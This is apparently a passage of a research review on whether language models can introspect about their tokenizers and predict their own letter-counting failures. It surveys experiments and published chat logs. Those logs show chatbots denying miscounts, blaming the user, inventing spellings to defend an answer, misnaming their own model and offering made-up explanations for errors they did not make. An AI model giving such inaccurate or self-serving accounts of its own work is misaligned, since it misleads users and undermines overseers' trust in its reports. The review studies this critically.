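Another test is to train a model to report token counts. *Introspection Adapters*, which describes a method for training models to report their own learned behaviours, notes that such training is hard to scale because correct labels are scarce. Labels for token counts are unlimited, since the tokenizer can produce them for any text. If a model gave exact counts for new texts after only a few examples, it probably had the count already, whereas a model that needed many examples was probably learning to count.

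The examples would have to include unusual splits, because a model could otherwise succeed by learning how its tokenizer treats common words. Tang and colleagues warned of this problem, which they call "causal bypass". But training on explanations doesn't always produce mere imitation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often fitted its own current behaviour better than that of the model it had learned from, as long as the training explanations stayed close enough to its own behaviour.

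### Tests of introspection on other subjects

Most research on introspection in language models isn't about tokens, but it gives some idea of how much a model can report about its own processing. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of the output. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks.

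To predict the second character of its response, a model must predict what it would write and how that is spelled. The correct answer doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the word, so success is not evidence of knowledge about tokens. The models Binder and colleagues tested failed to predict the length of their own responses. That task is closer to counting tokens, but it concerns text the model has not yet written.

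Song, Mahowald and Hu object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that the models in that comparison differed in many ways, which might explain the advantage. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no special training. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training.

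Their method compares two measurements of a model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one: which sentence the model gives the higher probability, and which it picks when asked for the better English sentence. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

In tests by Song, Mahowald and Hu, models answered most questions about grammar correctly, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. The result was the same when the models had to choose the likelier next word, whether in text from Wikipedia and the news or in strings of random words. The researchers conclude that the answers reflect real knowledge of language but show no privileged access to the model's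 own probabilities. They allow that larger, closed models might do better.

The models had no special insight even on the word-prediction task, which is close to what a language model does at every step. But the questions were about which word is likelier, not how the tokenizer had split it. The comparison with near-twins would not work for tokens, because near-twins share a tokenizer and receive the same tokens, so each could report the other's tokens as well as its own.

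Lindsey found more positive results by changing a model's internal values directly. For example, Lindsey recorded Claude's internal values while it processed text in capitals and subtracted the values for a control text to get a pattern for the concept "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its internal values in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

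Claude reported the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In a related experiment, models copied a sentence correctly while also reporting a concept that Lindsey had injected at the same positions. At least some models can therefore distinguish the text they read from an unusual internal state. A model with this ability might also be able to repeat "farmer" and report that it had been tokenized unusually, but Lindsey did not change any tokens.

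Lederman and Mahowald (2026) later repeated the injection experiment on open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9 percent of trials but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent. The figures for Llama were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

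The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify it, and then guess a common, concrete word.

The controls also give some reason for caution about the detection rates. At one setting, 29 percent of Qwen's coherent answers included the claim that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Part of the apparent detection was a tendency to answer yes to strange questions, though the detection effect remained at some layers where this tendency was weaker.

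Llama-3.1-8B's trouble with misspellings looks similar, in that the model seems to react to something odd in its input and misidentify it, but the cause is probably different. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that open models detect injections without false positives, and Macar writes in a summary that the ability is absent in base models and emerges in later training. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, confused unusual tokens with misspellings about as much as the instruct version did. Zheng and colleagues also supplied the word "misspelling" in their test, whereas the models in the injection experiments came up with "apple" on their own.

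*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) includes Llama-3.1-8B among the small models in its injection experiments, so a similar test for tokens could use the same model. Researchers would tell the model that they sometimes split its input into unusual tokens, split it that way in half of the trials, and ask whether it noticed. They would also need trials with misspelled words split in the usual way, to see whether the model reports those as unusual splits too. They should also ask where the unusual splits fall, because a model could answer the first question correctly by detecting only that something is odd.

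## Tests of whether models can predict their own failures

A model that cannot report how the tokenizer split a word may still be able to predict that it will miscount the letters. It could show this by stating a low probability of success before the attempt, or by changing its method unprompted, such as by spelling the word out or running a short program. These signs can occur separately, since a model may predict failure and then answer in its usual way, or spell out every word by default without predicting an error.

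### Stated chances of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task while reasoning and then report the result as a forecast.

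They measured overconfidence as

(average forecast) − (share of tasks solved)

and it was positive for every model. A forecast can be too high and still carry information, however. A model that says 90 percent for tasks it usually solves and 80 percent for tasks it usually fails is overconfident, but it can tell the tasks apart. Most of the models did this better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at it, although the Claude models seemed to be improving on both measures.

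Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying one dollar for a success and charging one dollar for a failure, and chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline jobs were roughly sensible given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier after failing and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. So if a model predicts a miscount after two miscounts in the same conversation, it may be basing the prediction on those earlier failures.

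More recent models are overconfident too. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected models' forecasts of their own success on tasks done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

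Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of a count it has just given is a poor test of whether it can predict its own failures. It is better to ask before the attempt, because a model may be more confident in an answer once it has given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. When the models gave their ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", the difference averaged 27 points on a 100-point scale.

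No published study seems to have collected such forecasts for letter counting, spelling or long sums. The results on programming don't show how well models would predict their performance on these tasks, because a model may misjudge its programming and still judge its counting well, or the reverse.

The closest result on arithmetic is in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026). They asked ten small open models to estimate their chance of answering multiple-choice questions correctly in science, medicine and arithmetic. The arithmetic test questions were multiplications by a single digit, such as 48213 × 7. The estimates had almost no predictive value, as their correlation with the models' actual accuracy averaged 0.04 across all models and subjects.

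Yax and colleagues then trained the models to predict their own accuracy, reading the forecast from a probe instead of from the model's words. The average correlation rose to 0.73. On arithmetic, where the training questions closely resembled the test questions, the forecasts followed the true accuracy. On science and medicine, they followed something else more closely, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency:

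consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all its probability on one.

A forecast based on consistency works if the model's answers are less consistent on the questions it gets wrong. The trained forecasts were far too high on many questions where the model reliably picked the same wrong answer. Letter counting could cause the same problem. If a model nearly always answers "1", as Datta and colleagues' small Qwen and Gemma models did, and puts most of its probability on that answer, the forecast will be high even when the right answer is 2 or 3.

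### Forecasts about oneself and about AI in general

A model might accurately predict its own failures without self-knowledge, by relying on what it has learned about language models in general. Similarly, a person can predict that a toddler they have never met will struggle to tie shoelaces.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They used nine evaluations covering knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a user's objections, exploiting flawed scoring rules, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other misconduct by AI agents. They tested six small and mid-sized models, as well as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the latter three with reasoning both on and off, for a total of twelve entries.

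Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject after the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 percent for every subject, so its predictions did not identify the subjects in which it was more likely to give in.

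As a control, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model's answers about itself draw on information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

| Information given | Whose forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
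| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A different model acting as analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
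| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | +0.35 |

The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the general question was not clearly better than the personal one. In a further check, each model's forecasts about itself fitted its own behaviour at +0.27 and the other models' behaviour at +0.25.

The large models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting their own behaviour, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Where reasoning improved these predictions, it also improved answers to the question about AI agents in general. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained models' predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

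Asking the model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, consistently made its predictions more flattering. When it had only a description of the situation, it predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, its predictions were higher.

These results are only informative about self-knowledge if the models differ from each other. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation is specific to a model:

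model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

In this formula, r is the correlation between a model's results and the average results of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 98 percent of c, the share is about 0.04.

That is roughly the figure for the "Capability" evaluation, which measures accuracy in different subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same subjects were hard for nearly all the models, so a model could predict its own results well without any self-knowledge. When the models were shown the exact questions, their forecasts scored +0.43 about themselves and +0.40 about AI agents in general.

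Evaluations where models differ most should therefore give the strongest evidence. In two of these, the model acted as an airline customer service agent, and the researchers recorded how often it broke the airline's rules or passed the customer to a human. Here the questions about the model itself scored higher than the general ones, at +0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking rules and +0.22 versus +0.02 for passing customers on. But each model had only seven conditions, so the advantage may be noise.

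The same problem applies to letter counting, which was not among the nine evaluations. Many language models miscount letters, so a model that correctly predicts it may miscount them may be relying only on general knowledge about language models. Predictions for individual words would not necessarily be better evidence of self-knowledge, since a model could predict its errors fairly well just from knowing that repeated letters are harder to count.

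Two of Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks illustrate the difference. On the first, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen never did. The matching forecasts are what we would expect if both models had a similar idea of the task's difficulty. On the second, GLM-5.2 forecast 96 percent and solved it 29 times, while Qwen forecast 18 percent and solved it once. These forecasts fit each model's own results, but two tasks chosen as illustrations can't show which pattern is typical.

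### Spelling out or running code unprompted

One argument in online discussions is that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they don't expect the task to be hard. Even if the word arrives as a single token, a model has learned how that token is spelled, so it can write out the letters and count them. Fairly small models can do this when told to. According to the argument, they don't do it unprompted because they are unaware of their limitations, so the user has to write a better prompt.

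The spelling and reasoning experiments support most of this argument, but the last step is less certain. A model might answer immediately because it learned in training to give short answers to short questions, regardless of how likely it would say it is to answer correctly.

*Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to test the last step. The researchers asked models, under several conditions, how often a letter occurs in a word and in which positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how often the model used code.

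| Condition | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: used code | GPT-4o mini: correct | GPT-4o mini: used code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 24% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Told to answer in text | 71% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Told to write code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code tool available, no instruction | 89% | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| Told to rate its confidence in code and in text, then choose | 93% | 79% | 51% | 0% |

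The first two rows support the argument, because telling both models to answer in text was enough to make them far more accurate. The instruction probably also asked for a step-by-step analysis, as it does in an example Chen and colleagues give for another task.

When the models had a code tool, they nearly always used it without being asked. GPT-4o mini always did, but it never chose code after rating its confidence, and it got almost half of the questions wrong. GPT-3.5 also never chose code in this condition and got 95 percent wrong. If these models had run code because they expected to fail in text, they should have given text a low rating.

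This comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Their instructions were to begin with text if the two ratings were close, and they apparently had to write code for the researchers to run instead of calling a built-in tool. Still, the simplest explanation is that having the tool prompts the models to use it, because OpenAI trained them to work with it.

GPT-4o's choices in multiplication are better evidence of foresight, because they followed the difficulty of the problem. When it could run code, it multiplied small numbers in text and used code for very large ones, and it was right in both cases. Its errors came on numbers in between, where it often worked in text when it should have used code. It used code for 77 percent of the problems and got all of these right. It answered the other 23 percent in text and got most of them wrong (16 percent of all problems).

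GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 used code for anything slightly complicated and got every multiplication right. Their success is weaker evidence about foresight than GPT-4o's mixed record, because a simple habit of using code for multiplication would produce the same result.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current reasoning models often copy out the letters before they count, contrary to the argument that models won't do this. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), the small open model gpt-oss-20b counted characters correctly 97.2 percent of the time in its thinking mode when given four solved examples.

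But these models also reason when they have no particular need to. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) used 10,000 words whose letters were meant to be hard to count. Each word had at least three copies of the letter to be counted and two identical letters in a row. Telling reasoning models to answer directly did not make them skip or shorten their reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that many ordinary models also write out their reasoning when asked only for the answer, and that how often they do this varies widely across 29 open models.

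In other cases, a person decides how much the model reasons. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) uses letter counting to check whether a high reasoning setting makes models work more carefully. A developer may also have instructed the model to count step by step. Spelling out a word under these conditions isn't evidence that the model expected to fail.

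A model may also have learned a routine for one famous question, how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents signs that developers trained recent models on this word specifically, and Gemini miscounted when given a variant with an extra r and a parenthesis. A model that expected trouble with letters in general should be at least as careful with the altered word as with the original.

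*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence helps predict when it will decline to answer, even after accounting for the confidence implied by its output probabilities. If the same holds for letter counting, a model should spell words out more often when its stated chance of success is low. If it spells words out only from habit, it should do so equally often whatever chance it states.

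### Separating foresight about tokens from foresight about difficulty

A model that correctly predicts it will count letters less accurately in "unbelievable" than in "cat" may only know that long words are harder. To test whether its predictions depend on tokens, researchers would need words that match in length, frequency and number of copies of the counted letter, but that the tokenizer splits differently.

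Asking for a letter's position would suit this better than asking for a count, since in Uzan and Pinter's tests GPT-4o made more position errors on letters inside longer tokens. Researchers could therefore pair eight-letter words that both have their only "m" in fifth place. In one word, the tokenizer would keep all eight letters together. In the other, it would split the word after the fourth letter, so that the "m" begins a new token. The results would depend on what the forecasts are based on:

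| Basis of the forecast | Forecast for a longer word | Forecast when the letter is deep inside a long token |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed opinion of its own ability | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The general difficulty of the word | Lower | Unchanged |
| How the model's tokenizer splits the word | Depends on the split | Lower |

The model would have to give its forecast with reasoning switched off, as in Barkan and colleagues' study. Otherwise, it could spell the word, find the letter and then report near-certainty. In separate runs, it would attempt the task many times to confirm that the split affects its accuracy. If accuracy were the same for both words, the same forecast for both would be correct. Researchers could then switch reasoning on and record whether the model spells out the unsplit words more often than the split ones.

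A model might still have learned which words people have found to be hard for chatbots. To rule this out, researchers could give two models with different tokenizers the same words, each split by only one of the tokenizers. Both models would predict failures on the same words if their forecasts reflected general knowledge, but on different words if the forecasts reflected their own tokenizers. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general would also be a useful control.

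Even then, a model could be using what it learned about how its tokenizer usually splits each word, rather than the actual tokens in its input. As in the proposed test of token counts, researchers could check this in an open model by splitting the same word into different tokens, again with misspelled words as a control.

It would also help to know how much difficulty a model expects when counting doesn't depend on tokenization. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a suitable game, in which the model sees one letter per turn and has to say which of two target letters appeared more often. In one version, the model can answer early or wait for more letters. Researchers could ask the model before each game how well it expects to do, then check whether it waits longer when it expects to do badly.

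## Recorded conversations in which assistants explain their miscounts

Since 2024, journalists, bloggers and ordinary users have published many conversations in which a chatbot gets a letter count wrong and the user objects or asks for the reason. Some chatbots denied the error, and others admitted it and blamed a slip. None of the chatbots in these conversations attributed its own miscount to tokenization, the best-known explanation, though one blamed tokens for a mistake by another company's model.

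### Denying the error

*AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, includes several exchanges from August 2024. In one, quoted from the magazine Inc, ChatGPT said that "strawberry" has two r's. The user spelled the word out and counted three. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" to make it seem as if there were three. It blamed the user's method for the disagreement, although spelling a word out is a good way to count its letters. In another, the chatbot argued that the r in "straw" is part of the word but doesn't change the total.

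One reader of the blog asked ChatGPT to comment on the article. ChatGPT agreed that even sophisticated models make basic errors, but in the same sentence it wrongly said that the correct number of r's was one.

9to5Google, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT often argued with users about the third r in "strawberry". A year later, GPT-5 did the same with "blueberry". Healy (2025), in *Blueberry Hill*, published a conversation from 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, in which it said the word has three b's and defended this answer against repeated objections. Its tone was friendly and confident, with phrases such as "Yep", "Nope" and "Let's slow it down".

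In *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT-5 and its hyped 'PhD level' intelligence*, the forum user speak easy (2025) quotes more of GPT-5's defence from a Guardian report. GPT-5 wrote that the middle of "blueberry" "almost trips you up" and praised the word's "little bb moment". "Blueberry" has no double b, so GPT-5 had made up a spelling that fitted its count.

### "Seventeen" spelled aloud

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that a content creator called Husk posted on 13 September 2026. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen", and it answered three instead of four. It also said that it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", and still counted three e's.

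Husk said there were four e's, and ChatGPT kept repeating that there were three until Husk pointed out that ChatGPT had now spelled out four e's about five times. ChatGPT said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

An OpenAI employee replied to the video that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, rather than GPT-6. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the video, describes a model that can listen and speak at the same time and pass harder reasoning to other models. The employee said GPT-Live-1 had not passed Husk's question to another model. Husk asked why a user's objections would not make it do so, and the employee called that a good point.

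ChatGPT was therefore wrong about both the word and which model it was. GPT-5 had made a similar mistake in August 2025. When asked whether it was ChatGPT-5, it answered that it was not and that it used the GPT-4o architecture, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. Tokenizers differ between models, so a model that misidentifies itself may also describe the wrong tokenizer.

### Why hidden letters cannot be the whole cause

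Tokenization can hide the letters of "seventeen" from a model only until the model spells the word. In the video, ChatGPT correctly spelled it out letter by letter several times. It then only had to count the e's in the list it had just made.

Hidden letters might still explain its first answer, but not why it kept that answer. One possible reason is that a language model continues the conversation it has been given, and several earlier uses of "three" make another more likely. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own reply.

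Weak counting may also explain the miscount. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini counted separate letters much better when it kept a running count. ChatGPT spelled "seventeen" aloud but stated no running count before giving the total.

The usual explanation may not describe the input correctly in this case, because Husk spoke the question and a voice model may receive sound in a form other than the text tokens for "seventeen".

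According to the blogger minimaxir (2025), Healy also typed "blueberry" in several formats, including one that put each letter in its own token, and GPT-5 still wrongly answered three every time. This is some evidence that tokenization is not the whole cause, but the attempts were not independent, because Healy made them all in one conversation and GPT-5's earlier wrong answers were still in its context.

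minimaxir's own test avoided this problem by starting afresh each time. It asked ten models how many times r appears in "strawberry", 100 times each, and all of them except Gemini 2.5 Flash were right every time. It then asked how many times b appears in "blueberry", 274 times each. Most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong.

Some of GPT-5 Chat's wrong answers included a breakdown of the word. One contained the spelling "blueberrby", and another counted "one more b before the final part". Many of its correct answers first gave the count as three, then corrected it while going through the letters, so spelling the word out did help on some attempts.

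Hidden letters also don't easily explain why GPT-5 counted one b too many, since a model that misses letters inside its tokens should count too few. GPT-5 may have learned to answer "three" to questions about "strawberry" and carried this over to another berry, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In December 2024, the linguist Mark Liberman asked ChatGPT-4o how many e's are in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence, an exchange he describes in Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*. ChatGPT listed the words with a count for each, but it left some out and gave a total of 56 instead of 50. It gave the wrong count for 10 of the sentence's 71 words. For example, it counted two e's in "dissolve", which has one.

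Letters hidden by tokenization could explain a wrong count for "dissolve", but not the wrong total. ChatGPT had already written down every count and only needed to add them, and they add up to 55. When Liberman asked for the total again, ChatGPT wrote a short program and got 50.

In the comments, a reader named Yuval called tokenization the root cause of the miscounts and complained that the post didn't mention it. Liberman replied that this doesn't explain why ChatGPT keeps using a method that fails when it can also use one that works. Yuval answered that ChatGPT predicts text rather than choosing between methods of counting, and that it needs special training to recognise when it should run a program. This is a reasonable answer, but it attributes part of the problem to training rather than to the tokenizer.

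### Blaming a slip

The conversation most informative about the causes of miscounts comes from Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*. On the day GPT-5 was released, a reporter asked it which US states have an R in their names. It gave the right total, 21, but its list included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota, which have no R. The reporter then challenged it on individual states, sometimes with false claims.

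| State | Has an R? | What the reporter wrote | What GPT-5 replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No | Why did you include it? | It was a "straight-up goof" |
| Vermont | Yes | Why did you include it? | It has an R, which people skip when they read fast |
| Vermont | Yes | It doesn't have an R | It has none, and the mistake was a "phantom letter" moment |
| Oregon | Yes | It doesn't have an R | It has none, and GPT-5 should have slowed down |
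| Alaska | No | It does have an R | It has none, as the spelling shows |

GPT-5 had been right about Vermont and Oregon, so when it blamed a phantom letter and its own haste, it can't have been describing the cause of an error. Its explanation for Minnesota was of the same type, so it is also weak evidence of a cause, even though that error was real. Lindsey's condition that an introspective report must be grounded rules out such answers, because a grounded explanation would depend on whether something had gone wrong.

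The word "goof" also describes an error without explaining its cause. Google's Gemini gave a similarly uninformative answer in September 2024, in an exchange that a reader posted on Language Log. It had counted two r's in "strawberry", and when the reader counted three, it agreed and said that it "must have missed one", which only restates that its count was one too low.

A model that accepts a correction hasn't necessarily counted again, either. Another reader reported that GPT-3.5 first found one r in "strawberry" and would then agree to any number up to seven, as long as the reader raised it by one each time. The novelist John Scalzi described a chatbot that accepted the right number and then gave the wrong one when asked again in the same conversation. Gemini, by contrast, answered three when its user repeated the question.

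GPT-5 was harder to persuade about some things than others. It spelled out "Alaska" and held to its answer through several increasingly forceful messages. But while defending that answer, it incorrectly added that Washington and Wisconsin have an R.

### Blaming tokens

In the forum thread that speak easy started about GPT-5, another user posted Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply to the story about "blueberry". Describing itself as "an AI myself", Gemini explained that language models process tokens rather than whole words, and suggested that a model might receive "blueberry" as "blue", "ber" and "ry".

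This split doesn't explain the error, because "blue" has one b, "ber" has one and "ry" has none, which gives the correct total of two. Gemini identified both b's, then wrote that GPT-5 had somehow got stuck in a loop or made a logical error. That loop or error would have to account for the whole mistake, but Gemini didn't explain what it was. Later in the same reply, Gemini suggested that GPT-5 had remarked on the word's bouncy sound to justify a conclusion it had already reached. This explanation fits the conversation better.

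Gemini also had no access to GPT-5's tokens or internal values. Being a language model gave it no advantage over a person who had read the same articles about tokenizers.

People make the same kind of mistake when they explain a chatbot's errors. Dataconomy's *GPT 5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) reports that OpenAI's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", and argues that the model answers two because two of these tokens contain an r. But in GPT-4o's tokenizer, "strawberry" after a space is a single token. If GPT-5.2's tokenizer does the same, counting the tokens that contain an r would give an answer of one in an ordinary sentence.

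The rule also predicts answers for other words poorly. It implies that a model will find one r in "berry" if that is a single token. In December 2024, a Language Log reader found that ChatGPT correctly counted two in "berry" and three in "elderberry", but only two in "cranberry", which has three. Those answers came from an earlier model, so they don't refute the article's account of GPT-5.2, but they show that counting tokens instead of letters doesn't explain ChatGPT's answers in general.

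In some conversations, a chatbot would have had better grounds for blaming its tokens. In August 2024, the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* reported that ChatGPT found all three r's when the user typed the word with spaces between the letters. This result would have supported a claim by ChatGPT that tokenization caused an earlier miscount of the unspaced word, though the blogger had previously had only mixed success with the same method. The controlled experiments showed that tokens make such errors more likely when a model answers at once.

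### A correct answer to one question

By December 2024, ChatGPT often counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly, but its answer depended on the wording. A Language Log reader got the right answer when asking how many instances of the letter R there are in the word "strawberry", but got "two" when asking how many Rs are in strawberry. Liberman concluded that any special fix for the question was fragile. The first question also put the word in quotation marks, which can change its tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of wording and tokenization.

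*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* contains later examples. Its screenshots from 16 November 2025 cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and include misspelled and made-up words as well as variants of the standard question. The paper says that the failures were not hard to find and were selected from a few attempts to trip the models up. It offers further screenshots, from 7 January 2026, as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. minimaxir's results also suggest this, since GPT-5 Chat was right about "strawberry" in all 100 trials but often wrong about "blueberry".

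After such training, a model might say "three" because it learned the answer to this question. It would then be wrong to say that it had counted the letters, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not match how it added 36 and 59. A correct answer can therefore come with a false explanation, and most published conversations would not show this, because users rarely ask a chatbot to explain a correct answer.

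### Glitch tokens

In an older set of conversations, tokenization was clearly the cause, but the models gave other reasons. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp*, noticed some odd tokens near the centre of the set of 50,257 while studying the embeddings of OpenAI's GPT models. These included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", each with a leading space. Some of the strings appear to be Reddit usernames.

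People now call these glitch tokens. A tokenizer and a model can learn from different text, so a string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost never appear in the model's. The model then has little or no chance to learn what the token means or how to write it.

Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat such strings, using twelve slightly different requests. It often failed, and its replies included the following:

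| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Not hearing | "I'm sorry, I didn't hear you" |
| Not understanding | "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Being unable or unwilling | "I can't say that" |
| Another word | "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| A false spelling | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" for "SpaceEngineers" |
| An insult | "You're a jerk" |

GPT-3's claim that it had not heard the request was false, because it had received the request in writing. "I don't know what you're talking about" was closer to the truth, since the model had learned almost nothing about the token. But that phrase is common in conversation, and GPT-3 also replied with insults and invented words, so there is little reason to treat the phrase as a report about the token. GPT-3 did not mention tokens in any of the published replies.

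By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer behaved this way, although Rumbelow and Watkins could still get strange replies from GPT-3. Other models also had glitch tokens. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In January 2025, Willison reported in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that the token " Nameeee" was mistaken for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

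Errors on glitch tokens differ from ordinary miscounts because the model has no good information about the token. A model usually knows how to spell "strawberry" but may fail to use that knowledge when counting letters. It can mistake a glitch token for a different word and answer fluently about that word, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Selection, chance and leading questions

Published conversations can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a certain kind of explanation, but not how often, because people tend to share replies that are funny or alarming. They are less likely to post a reply in which the chatbot accepts a correction and sensibly mentions tokens, which may be why no such reply appears among these examples.

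Popular questions also reach so many people that rare replies are bound to turn up. Suppose that a chatbot gives some absurd explanation in one of every 10,000 conversations, and that 50,000 people ask the question. The chance that at least one of them gets the absurd explanation is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

A single viral screenshot is therefore compatible with a reply that hardly anyone else would see.

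Each recorded answer also depends partly on chance. One of Healy's students asked GPT-5 about "blueberry" and got the right answer. The reader who tested Gemini on "strawberry" could see several drafts of its reply, and one was correct. When the reader asked again, every draft gave the count as two. Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-3 could give different answers to the same request about a glitch token even with the randomness setting at zero.

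Users often don't know which model they are talking to, either. At its release, GPT-5 passed each question to a stronger or weaker model without telling the user, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said this system had been broken. minimaxir ruled out this routing as the cause of the "blueberry" errors by sending the question directly to GPT-5 Chat, but Husk could not do the same in the voice mode.

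How users ask also has a large effect on the explanation. Most tell the chatbot it is wrong before it explains anything, and many also give it the right number. Even the question "Why did you include Minnesota on the list?" implies a mistake. A chatbot can respond to that hint by apologizing and making an excuse without having found the error itself.

No published study seems to have counted the explanations that chatbots give for their miscounts. minimaxir's test comes closest, but it recorded only the numbers in the answers. A useful count would require asking a model the same neutral question, such as "How did you get that?", after both right and wrong answers. It would also require some trials in which the user wrongly calls a correct answer a mistake, to measure how often the model explains an error it did not make, as GPT-5 did with Vermont and Oregon.

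## Where a model's explanation of its tokenizer comes from

A model can say "I read tokens, not letters" without access to its own tokens, just as people can say that their liver filters their blood without feeling it happen. The statement follows from two facts a model can learn from text: language models read tokens, and the assistant is a language model.

A model can attribute a letter-counting mistake to its tokenizer without reasoning through the cause. It learned to write by predicting text, and on the web an answer about tokens often follows a question about why a chatbot miscounted letters, so the model is likely to give such an answer when a user asks. It would probably give the same answer even if an experimenter had supplied the question in single-letter tokens, so the explanation would fail Lindsey's grounding condition for introspection.

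A model's explanation of its tokenizer can come from public writing about earlier models, from the developer training the model how to talk about itself, or from the system prompt.

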